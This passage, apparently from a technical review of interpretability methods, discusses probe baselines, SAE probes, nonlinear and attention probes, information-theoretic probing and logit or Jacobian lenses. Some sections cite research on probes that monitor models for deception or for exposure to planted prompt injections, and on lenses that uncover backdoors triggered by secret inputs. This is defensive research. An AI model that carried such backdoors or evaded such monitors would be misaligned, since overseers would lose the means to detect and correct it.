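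The right penalty strength varies from dataset to dataset. If every activation doubles in size, weights half as large give the same scores, and the penalty falls to a quarter. The loss is also a sum over examples, so at *C* = 1 the penalty has less influence with 1,000 examples than with 20. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried ten values of *C* between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵ for each dataset. They chose among these using a single validation set for more than 128 examples, sixfold cross-validation for 13 to 128, and cross-validation holding out two examples at a time for 4 to 12. With three or fewer, they had to choose by the training score.

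Differences in scale between coordinates cause a separate problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Extremely large values in a few coordinates, often at particular token positions, cause this. Leaving out the first token reduced the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

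Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and is unrelated to the label, while another has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and class means 2 apart. With 25 examples per class, the class means of the first coordinate could easily differ by 28 by chance. A difference-in-means probe would then give the useless coordinate a weight of 28 and the useful one about 2, and its AUC would be barely above 0.5. After standardisation, the chance difference shrinks to 0.28 and the AUC rises to about 0.91. Logistic regression is less vulnerable, but its penalty still discourages the large weights that a coordinate with small values needs. Standardising each coordinate can't fix a dominant direction spread over many of them. Fixing that requires whitening the activations or removing the direction.

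### When one class is rare

If 5% of the examples are positive, a probe that always predicts the negative class has an accuracy of 95% but an AUC of only 0.5. In logistic regression, imbalance mostly changes the constant *b*, which shifts all scores equally and so doesn't change the AUC. The bigger problem is that a few positive examples give a poor estimate of what the positive class looks like. Imbalance is often corrected by weighting the loss so that both classes have the same total weight.

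Discarding negative examples to balance the training set can make a probe perform worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam in emails with one to ten positive examples. Adding 1,750 negatives raised the average AUC by 0.045 compared with training on equal numbers of both classes. On a benchmark of dishonest answers, adding 340 negatives raised it by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains fell to 0.000 and 0.007 respectively. These are averages over the five best probe types they tried, so the gains for a linear probe may differ.

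They fixed *C* at 1 instead of tuning it on a validation set, because someone with three examples of misbehaviour can't spare any for validation. This is realistic, but any method compared with such a probe should also be left untuned.

The test sets were balanced, which is harmless for the AUC but matters when judging how well a probe would work as a monitor. If a probe catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 1% of negatives, 99% of its alarms are correct on a balanced test set, but only about 7% are correct when one example in 1,000 is positive.

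### How a probe becomes a weak baseline

Leaving the regularisation parameter *C* at its default is an easy mistake to make, because the software gives no warning. A validation AUC that changes considerably when *C* changes tenfold is a sign of the problem. A perfect training score doesn't reveal it, since a well-tuned probe may have one too. The solution is to search a wide range of *C* values and extend the range if the best value lies at either end.

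Skipping standardisation often causes a convergence warning, or a score that changes markedly when the activations are rescaled. Another sign is a difference-in-means probe that scores near chance while logistic regression scores well. Standardising and refitting usually solves the problem. If it doesn't, whitening is the next thing to try.

If probes on neighbouring layers do much better, that is a sign that the layer was chosen arbitrarily. Kantamneni and colleagues found that their ordinary probes worked best at layer 20 on Gemma-2-9B and, by a small margin, at layer 16 on Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers should use validation data to choose the layer separately for each method they compare.

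The choice of token can lower a score or inflate it. A probe that reads a token before the decisive words will score near chance, however good the fit. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, and a single feature that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82 at the last token. To prevent this, one can end every text with the same phrase and read the activation there.

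A threshold carried over from other data leads to near-chance accuracy despite a high AUC. An activation oracle showed the same pattern on the sycophancy task because it defaulted to "No". The fix is to reset every method's threshold on validation examples from the new data, or to compare only AUCs.

### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, converts an activation into a much longer list of feature values *z*, nearly all of them zero, from which it approximately reconstructs the activation. Many features appear to correspond to recognisable concepts. The main argument for fitting probes to *z* instead of the activation is that if one of these features matches the property of interest, a probe should need few labels to find it.

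In the version that Kantamneni and colleagues used, the researcher first computes, for every feature *i*,

*dᵢ* = | mean of *zᵢ* over positive examples − mean of *zᵢ* over negative examples |

and keeps the *k* features with the largest *dᵢ*, typically 16 or 128. The second step is a logistic regression on these features with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to zero. Both steps may use only training data. Because *dᵢ* depends on scale, it can favour a feature with large values over one that separates the classes better. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that normalising the features helps when *k* is below 32, but that the simple formula is adequate for larger values.

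However, the SAE may discard information that the probe needs, and the usual measure of reconstruction can hide this. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations, but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The SAE has also learned from a large amount of unlabelled text, so matching only the labelled data favours the SAE probe.

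### Does another method improve the toolbox?

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 yes/no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether one sentence implies another. Their ordinary methods were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all applied to the last token's activation.

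They asked whether a researcher who already has these methods would benefit from adding SAE probes, a test they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they pick the ordinary method with the best validation AUC and record its test AUC. They then add the SAE probes, pick again by validation AUC, and record the new test AUC. The gain is

Δ = AUC_test(best of ordinary and SAE methods) − AUC_test(best of ordinary methods)

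where "best" always refers to validation data. Δ can be negative if a new method does well on the validation set by luck. Choosing by test AUC instead would make almost any addition look useful. If two methods are equally good and their test AUCs vary independently by about 0.02, the higher of the two will be about 0.01 too high on average.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain at any setting.

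When labels are noisy or the data has shifted, the validation set no longer resembles the test set, so the study compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe. Flipping up to half of the training labels gave the SAE probe no advantage, and on eight datasets with shifted test examples it often did worse. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French.

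Kantamneni and colleagues favoured SAE probes by using average test scores to decide which SAEs and values of *k* to try, and by breaking validation ties in favour of SAE probes. But they also entered several SAE probes at once, which made it more likely that one would be selected by luck, and used the layer that was best for the ordinary methods. The ordinary methods also did better in a direct comparison without the selection step, so the test design alone doesn't explain the result.

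### A conclusion that changed with the baseline

The first report on this project, a blog post by Kantamneni and Engels, was favourable. They wrote that SAE probes beat the ordinary methods in 27% of cases, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. They also reported an advantage with noisy labels. Both percentages are consistent with the later finding, because a method that wins a quarter of the time is of little use if validation data can't show when. In a follow-up, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that promising results had repeatedly misled them. For instance, they had found wins on some very noisy datasets by taking the higher test AUC, but couldn't reproduce them when choosing by validation AUC.

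Another apparent gain for SAE probes shrank when an ordinary probe could also read several tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues first let SAE probes use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while the ordinary probes still read only the last token. The SAE probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% after the researchers added an ordinary probe with learned attention over all tokens.

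This may be relevant to a disagreement with Gallifant and colleagues (2025), who found that SAE classifiers beat last-token probes. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, agree that how the baseline is built matters. They caution that both studies examined pooling over tokens, so pooling can't be the whole explanation. Settling the disagreement would require a comparison using the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

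One commenter on the follow-up post objected to using a single layer for all tasks, because at an unsuitable layer an ordinary probe can combine many weakly related features, while an SAE probe can use only *k*. The reply agreed in principle but expected little difference. Goodfire, a company that has released its own SAEs, argues that such evaluations mostly used clean labels and little distribution shift, and so may underestimate SAE probes in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues tested noisy labels and distribution shift, but they flipped labels at random and used only eight shifted datasets, so their tests may not reflect the errors and shifts in real data.

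Other tests have mostly agreed with the negative result. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent, although they had first used SAEs to find misleading patterns in the data, which probably helped the linear probes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses synthetic activations, so the true features are known. Logistic regression reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. That experiment used two million activations, so it doesn't test whether SAEs help when labels are scarce. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a newer design clearly improves on older SAEs on one standard benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

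A good score for an SAE probe is limited evidence that training the SAE found meaningful features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with part of their weights frozen at random values scored within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when the probe could use five features.

The linear probe's advantage also has limits. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both methods fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. When a model's activations represent more concepts than they have dimensions, different combinations can produce the same activation, and no linear rule can then always recover the correct label. The paper proposes solving for the sparse features of each activation separately instead of relying on the SAE's trained encoder.

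## Adding a small nonlinear probe and controlling its capacity

A linear probe can fail even when the activation fully determines the label. Suppose one coordinate is 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false, while another is 1 if the model affirms the statement and 0 if it denies it. The model's answer is wrong exactly when the two coordinates differ. If all four combinations are equally common, every weighted sum of the two coordinates has an AUC of 0.5, but a probe with two hidden units can separate wrong answers from right ones perfectly.

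Such a success is hard to interpret because the model's activations may encode that its answer is wrong, or they may only encode two separate facts that the probe compares. A probe with more capacity can do more of this computation itself.

### What the extra weights do

A probe with one hidden layer computes

score = *v·g*(*Wh* + *b*) + *c*

where *W* has one row per hidden unit and *g* is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the example, the two hidden units can compute *g*(*h*₁ − *h*₂) and *g*(*h*₂ − *h*₁), whose sum is 1 when the coordinates differ and 0 when they agree. Without *g*, the two layers would collapse into a single weighted sum.

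An attention probe applies a weighted sum at every token position *s* and learns how much each position should count:

score = Σₛ *aₛ* (*v·hₛ*) + *c*, with *aₛ* = exp(*q·hₛ*) / Σₜ exp(*q·hₜ*)

The vector *q* determines how much weight each position gets, and *v* determines what the probe reads there. Tyagi and Heimersheim used essentially this form, with one head. A version by EleutherAI, a research organisation, has several heads, each with its own *q* and *v* and a learned bias towards earlier or later tokens.

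For activations with 4,096 coordinates and a yes/no label, the probes have these numbers of trained parameters:

| Probe | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4,096 + 1 | 4,097 |
| Attention, one head | 2 × 4,096 + 1 | 8,193 |
| Attention, eight heads with position weights | 8 × (2 × 4,096 + 1) | 65,544 |
| One hidden layer, 64 units | 64 × 4,096 + 64 + 64 + 1 | 262,273 |

The hidden layer adds nonlinearity at one position, whereas the attention head learns how much weight to give each position. With only one activation, an attention probe gives it a weight of 1 and becomes a linear probe. With *q* = 0, it weights all positions equally and becomes a linear probe on the mean activation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses that probe as one of its baselines. Averaging works poorly when one token is decisive. If that token scores 5 and the other 199 tokens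 score 0, the mean is 0.025. An attention probe can put 90% of its weight on the decisive token and score 4.5 if *q·h* is about 7.5 higher there than elsewhere.

To measure what nonlinearity adds, researchers should compare a hidden-layer probe with a linear probe on the same activation. To measure what learned selection adds, they should compare an attention probe with a linear probe on the mean of the same tokens, not with a last-token probe, which reads fewer activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses the same division and describes every probe as a pooling function followed by a readout. The division isn't perfectly clean, because one of the paper's pooling functions records how pairs of coordinates vary together over the text, which lets even a linear readout use products of coordinates.

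### Reading the answer or learning the task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied part-of-speech tagging on activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in the real task, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. They then trained the same kind of probe on these random tags, which it can predict only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

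The linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. It was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but far better at memorising the random ones, so Hewitt and Liang suggest its small advantage may come from the probe rather than the activations.

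Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised the probe's selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy at 97.2%. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and fewer training sentences also helped at suitable settings. Dropout, which randomly sets inputs to zero during training, was then the most popular way to limit such probes. It slightly lowered the full-size probe's selectivity, to 4.1.

Parameter counts alone are a poor guide to capacity. ELMo's activations have 1,024 coordinates, so the 10-unit probe has about 10,700 parameters and the linear probe has about 46,000. The linear probe is nevertheless more selective. When Hewitt and Liang restricted the linear probe to rank 10, giving it almost as many parameters as the 10-unit probe, its selectivity was 33.0.

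Nonlinearity did seem to help on a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, and a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0%. With settings chosen for selectivity, the one-hidden-layer probe scored 90.5% and the bilinear probe 91.0%, but a probe with two hidden layers still reached 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that some information about sentence structure is not available to a bilinear probe.

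### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. Let *Y* be the label, *A* the activation and H(*Y*) the entropy of the label, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. A probe's loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. For any probe,

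I(*Y*; *A*) ≥ H(*Y*) − average loss

where the average is over all cases the probe could meet, in practice estimated on held-out data. A more accurate probe has a lower loss and so gives a tighter estimate of the information in the activation. From this point of view, asking whether a probe read the answer or learned the task is a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict *Y* from *A* only if *A* carries information about *Y*.

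Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. A lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, and the most common tag for new words, would solve the control task as well as possible. Selectivity therefore penalises memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language. They also disagree with Hewitt and Liang about how to interpret the same errors. The hidden-layer probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe had combined a sign of plurality with a sign of a proper noun. Pimentel and colleagues replied that a more accurate probe makes fewer misleading errors overall.

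*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels measures only the probe. Its prompt-based probe had an accuracy of 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other evidence suggested the opposite. Accuracy on random labels also depends on how easily the probe can identify the word from the activation, and this varies between layers. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4), possibly because words are easier to identify in the first layer.

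Pimentel and colleagues' own control replaces the activation instead of the labels. They compared BERT's activations with word embeddings, which are the same wherever a word occurs, and called the difference in information the gain. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later argued that controlling the labels and controlling the activations are equivalent if the control is randomised. For part-of-speech tags, BERT's gain over fastText embeddings was positive in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, because the activation also determines the word, so the probes must have failed to extract some of the information, even though each estimate used the best of 50 trained probes. So in practice, even the best available probe measures what can be extracted with a given amount of data and tuning.

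Whether a flexible probe is appropriate depends on the claim. Pimentel and colleagues' argument applies to claims that information is present. If a verbalizer outperforms a linear probe but only matches a small nonlinear probe on the same activation, the comparison gives no evidence that the verbalizer extracts more information than a probe can. Selectivity is relevant to the narrower claim that the model has already put the information into an easily readable form. Neither approach shows that the model uses the information. Pimentel and colleagues also prove, under a mild assumption, that a sentence and its full set of activations contain the same information, so unrestricted mutual information cannot show that activations add information to the text.

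### Designing a control for texts

The random labels have to depend on something that recurs in the training and test sets. Choosing a random label for each transcript doesn't work if each transcript occurs once and the split keeps sources apart, because no probe can then predict the labels of new transcripts, however much it has memorised. Every probe would have a control AUC near 0.5, and selectivity would not reflect capacity.

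*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) bases its controls on position. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought recovers the right answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could use position as a cue. One control gives all states at the same position one random label, so a probe can solve it only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful cue. The real probes beat this second control by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and selectivity was positive for all 50 probes. These results are good evidence that the probes detect more than position.

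### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the activations and labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Their online code works like this:

1. Put the examples in a fixed order and cut them into blocks, usually of increasing size.
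2. Count log₂ *K* bits for each label in the first block, where *K* is the number of classes, because there is no trained probe yet.
3. Train a probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. Each label costs −log₂ of the probability the probe gave it, so a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits and a probability of 0.1 costs 3.3.
4. Retrain on all the blocks sent so far, encode the next, and continue to the end.

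The total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *pᵢ*(block *i* + 1)

where *t*₁ is the size of the first block and *pᵢ* comes from the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. Alice never sends the weights, because Bob can train the same probe on the labels he has already received.

To see how this can change a ranking, take 1,000 transcripts, half of them deceptive. All the numbers here are invented.

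| Probe trained on | Labels encoded | Linear, bits per label | Hidden layer, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 transcripts | 100 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| 200 transcripts | 200 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 400 transcripts | 600 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Total bits | 1,000 | 725 | 762 |

The hidden-layer probe does better by the last block, but its total code length is longer because it learned more slowly. With 100 examples it did worse than a coin flip, which needs 1 bit per label, because some of its confident predictions were wrong. A researcher would still choose it with thousands of labels, but not with 200.

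Voita and Titov tested a probe with two hidden layers on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's first layer, the description length was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the word-embedding layer, which has no context, the same type of probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% to 93.7%), presumably because each word has only one random tag but may have several real ones. The description length was still much shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits to 302. Across ten probe sizes on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight cases, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

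These results come from an old model and nearly a million labelled words. With only a few hundred labels, the total could depend noticeably on the order of the examples, so averaging over several orders makes sense.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the choice of probe part of the definition of information. Let *V* be a family of probes, such as all linear ones, and let H_V(*Y* | *A*) be the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach. The usable information is

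I_V(*A* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *A*)

where H_V(*Y*) is the lowest loss without the activation. If *V* contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a restricted family, computation can create usable information. An encrypted message and its decrypted version contain the same information in the ordinary sense, but a reader who can't break the code can use only the decrypted one. The same reasoning explains how probes can do better on later layers despite the data processing inequality.

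In the example of the model that answers wrongly, the usable information is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for probes with two hidden units. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, where a highly nonlinear encoding has high total but low usable information. Both numbers are correct, so much of the disagreement over capacity goes away if researchers state which probe family they used. They still have to choose that family themselves, because the definition of usable information doesn't determine it.

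Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend the idea to what an activation adds to baseline features *B*:

I_V(*A* → *Y* | *B*) = H_V(*Y* | *B*) − H_V(*Y* | *B*, *A*)

To estimate it, a researcher trains one probe on the baseline features joined to the activation, and another on the baseline features joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their losses on held-out data is the estimate. Suppose that the researcher also computes word frequencies for the 1,000 transcripts, trains on all of them and measures the loss on new ones. The average losses in bits, again invented, are:

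| Features | Linear | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Word frequencies | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Activation | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Adding the activation to the word frequencies reduces the linear probe's loss from 0.70 to 0.45 bits, so the activation contributes 0.25 bits beyond the word frequencies. Separately, the activation provides 0.40 bits and the word frequencies 0.30. The difference between these, 0.10 bits, understates the activation's contribution because it also subtracts the information that only the word frequencies capture.

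Adding the hidden layer lowers every loss that depends on features, but the activation adds only 0.20 bits because this probe also predicts better from the word frequencies. The baseline must therefore use the same kind of probe. Comparing a hidden-layer probe on both sets of features (0.42) with a linear probe on word frequencies (0.70) would attribute 0.28 bits to the activation, although part of that gain comes from the hidden layer.

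Hewitt and colleagues used the method to re-examine ELMo. The first layer provided 0.20 bits more information about coarse part-of-speech tags than word embeddings did, and the second provided 0.16 bits more. When they instead conditioned on the embeddings, the values were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline between layers was information that the embeddings already supplied.

Showing that activations add information beyond the text requires a baseline with stronger features than word frequencies, such as a prompted model's answer. Unlike AUC, loss in bits also depends on how well the probe's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, so an overconfident probe can appear to have extracted less information than it did.

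### Recent results with hidden layers

In theory, a probe with a ReLU hidden layer can match any linear probe on the same activation, since two hidden units can reproduce any weighted sum (*z* = *g*(*z*) − *g*(−*z*), where *g* is the ReLU). If it performs worse on a test set, the cause is the fitting or the amount of data. The toy division task of Saurez and colleagues shows that the gain over a linear probe can be large, but recent gains on ordinary language models have been small.

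*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes, each at its best layer, on 12 combinations of model and dataset. Their AUCs differed by at most 0.01 in every combination, and by at most 0.005 in 10 of them. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tried nonlinear probes in preliminary experiments, reached the same conclusions as with linear probes, and kept the linear ones.

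*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found a clearer gain when probing for the truth of medical answers written in four styles, including textbook prose and clinical notes. Adding a hidden layer of 128 units raised the average AUC by 0.037 on facts held out from training. An earlier version of the test gave an increase from 0.741 to 0.763. The paper concludes that a linear direction approximates the signal well, because the two probes' confidence intervals were clearly separate in only one of 16 combinations of model and style, where the gain was 0.059. But overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, particularly if both probes were tested on the same questions. The average gain was positive in all four styles, so hidden layers probably have a small advantage here.

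Other studies report losses. On *MedProb* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions about images, adding a hidden layer barely changed average accuracy, which went from 81.3% to 80.9% on one model and from 81.4% to 81.6% on another. But macro-F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, fell from 85.9% to 81.1% and from 82.3% to 71.3%, so the hidden-layer probes were probably worse on the rarer answers. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of hallucinations in mixed Hindi and English, found that hidden layers rarely helped much and did far worse in several conditions with little data. It attributes these losses to overfitting on the few examples of the rarer class.

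A nonlinear probe can also do worse than a linear one because it was tuned less well. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect whether an agent had been exposed to planted instructions. Across four layers, the linear probe's AUC ranged from 0.948 to 0.972, while the AUC of the probe with a hidden layer ranged from 0.892 to 0.947. All the probes used the same learning rate and batch size, and trained for ten passes through the data. These settings may have suited the linear probe better, so the result doesn't show that nonlinearity is useless for this task.

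Results may differ with more labels. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) adds products of coordinates to a linear probe and evaluates these terms only when an input is ambiguous. On WildGuardMix, a large safety dataset, this performed about as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more compute than a linear probe. The experiments didn't cover small datasets, where, according to the paper, both its own classifiers and hidden-layer probes would probably need stronger regularisation.

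### Recent results with attention

Attention probes are most useful when the decisive token could be anywhere, as in a long chain of thought. When Kantamneni and colleagues added one to their ordinary methods, the share of wins for sparse autoencoder probes fell by more than half. EleutherAI's results were more mixed. On one collection of text-classification datasets, probes on the mean activation beat last-token probes. An eight-head attention probe mostly outperformed the mean probes there, but a single-head probe had mixed results. On another collection, last-token probes beat mean probes. Even a single-head attention probe improved on the mean probes there, but an eight-head probe was not clearly better than a last-token probe.

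If an attention probe does worse than a last-token probe, it is probably poorly fitted, because an attention probe with a strong enough preference for late tokens becomes a last-token probe. EleutherAI found that mean probes improved when it trained them with L-BFGS, an optimiser well suited to convex problems, instead of AdamW, which it used for the attention probes. The eight-head probe always beat mean probes trained with AdamW, but it only usually beat those trained with L-BFGS. Training both kinds of probe with AdamW would have looked fair but exaggerated the benefit of attention.

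Class imbalance can affect a probe's performance more than its architecture does. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to 600 reference examples, so a probe can transfer between models. On these features, a one-head attention probe had a much lower AUC than a linear probe on the mean. Balancing the classes removed much of the difference, and on ordinary activations from a single model the two probes performed about equally.

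A fair baseline includes linear probes on the last token and on the mean, a hidden-layer probe on the same inputs, and an attention probe, with the final probe chosen by validation AUC. Each needs its own search over regularisation and, where it applies, learning rate. With only a few hundred labels, ten hidden units are a sensible starting point. If a hidden layer helps on a single activation, the activation contains information that the linear probe missed. If attention beats the mean on the same tokens, some positions are more informative than others, and plotting the weights *aₛ* shows which positions the probe relied on.

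## Reading activations through the model's vocabulary

Probes learn their weights from labelled examples, while vocabulary projection takes its weights from the target model's output matrix. Vocabulary projection therefore needs no labels but can only measure how strongly an activation favours particular tokens.

### From an activation to token scores

The final activation is the activation *h* at some earlier layer plus the updates that all later layers add to it. The logit lens leaves those updates out and applies the model's last two steps directly to *h*. The first step is normalisation. Llama and many other recent models divide the activation by its root mean square, rms(*h*), and multiply each coordinate by a learned gain *γ*:

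norm(*h*) = *γ* ⊙ *h* / rms(*h*)

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The second step multiplies the result by the output matrix, which has one row *uₜ* for each token *t*:

score of *t* = *uₜ* · norm(*h*)

At the last layer, these scores are the model's actual prediction.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model represents a statement as true, and picks the tokens "true" and "false". The difference between their scores is

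*s* = *w·h* / rms(*h*), with *w* = *γ* ⊙ (*u*_true − *u*_false)

Apart from the division by rms(*h*), this is a linear probe with no constant, and its weights are fixed before anyone labels an example. The division never changes the sign of *s*, but it can change which of two examples scores higher, and therefore the AUC. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) treats the logit lens, the tuned lens, linear probes and sparse autoencoders as versions of one operation, multiplying the activation by a matrix.

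### When the fixed direction fails

Take a model whose activations have three coordinates, with all gains equal to 1, *u*_true = (1, 0, 0) and *u*_false = (−1, 0, 0). The lens direction is then *w* = (2, 0, 0). Four statements produce these activations:

| Statement | Activation | Lens score | Score of a trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 2, 2) | 1.15 | 2 |
| True | (−1, 2, 2) | −1.15 | 2 |
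| False | (1, 2, −2) | 1.15 | −2 |
| False | (−1, 2, −2) | −1.15 | −2 |

The lens has an AUC of 0.5 because it uses only the first coordinate, which is unrelated to truth here. A probe trained on the labels can learn the weights (0, 0, 1) and separate the statements perfectly.

Whether a better lens would help depends on the later layers. If one of them copies the third coordinate into the first, (1, 2, 2) becomes (2, 2, 2) and (1, 2, −2) becomes (−2, 2, −2). The model then predicts the right token, and a lens that allowed for this step could read the answer earlier. If the third coordinate never influences the output, a lens can imitate the output without using that coordinate. The probe succeeds in both cases. Kongmanee (2025) warns in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* that the answer may be decodable from a layer even when the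 lens scores low there.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens approximates the later layers with a learned matrix *A* and shift *b* for each layer:

scores = *W* norm(*Ah* + *b*)

where *W* is the output matrix. In the example, *A* would copy the third coordinate into the first. Belrose and colleagues train *A* and *b* on ordinary text to minimise

KL(*p*_final ‖ *p*_lens) = Σₜ *p*_final(*t*) log(*p*_final(*t*) / *p*_lens(*t*))

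averaged over token positions. This divergence is zero when the lens and the finished model give every token the same probability. The model's own output supplies the training target, so no one has to label anything.

A tuned lens needs no labels, but training it still uses a budget of data and compute. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, the matrix has 4,096² entries and the shift another 4,096, which makes about 16.8 million trained numbers per layer and 537 million for a model with 32 layers. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained tuned lenses on 100 million tokens, which took about eight GPU-hours per model.

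The training objective also limits what the lens can show. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that aligning each layer with the final prediction may obscure the intermediate steps of a computation. For example, if a model's activations encode that a statement is false but its next token will be "Thank", the lens is trained to predict "Thank". The extra training also doesn't always help. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on vision-language models' image activations. These lenses improved interpretability over the plain lens by 1.8 percentage points for one of four model pairs and reduced it for the other three.

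### Newer corrections to the lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures what the later layers do to an activation instead of training a map to match the output. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and here each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final activation when one coordinate of *h* changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over token positions and 1,000 ordinary prompts to get one matrix *J* per layer, and compute

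scores = *W* norm(*Jh*)

The plain lens is the special case in which *J* leaves the activation unchanged. The average covers effects on both the current position and later ones, so a high score means that the activation tends to make the model output the token now or later. *Silent Alarm* (2026) stresses that the result is not a prediction of the next token, so next-token accuracy is the wrong way to evaluate it.

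Gurnee and colleagues report that the readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers and that the method covers only concepts with a single-token name. They worked mostly with large production models, and the blog post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* suggests that the results may not extend to small ones. Another post, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, suggests that errors build up as the derivatives pass back through many layers, and modifies the calculation to reduce them.

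The J++-lens uses a similar modification and also averages the Jacobian within each of eight clusters of activations. It combines the eight matrices with weights fitted on questions with known intermediate steps, so fitting it requires labels, though not from the task under test.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared these lenses as tools for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a fine-tuned model shows only after a secret trigger. They used each lens to decode the differences between the fine-tuned model and its base, and checked how high a word naming the behaviour ranked. For weight differences, the J++-lens ranked that word higher than the plain lens did in all 12 settings. For activation differences, both new lenses helped when the backdoor was a fixed reply or a favoured topic, but not when it was compliance with harmful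 requests. A comparison should therefore still include the plain lens.

### Choices that decide the score

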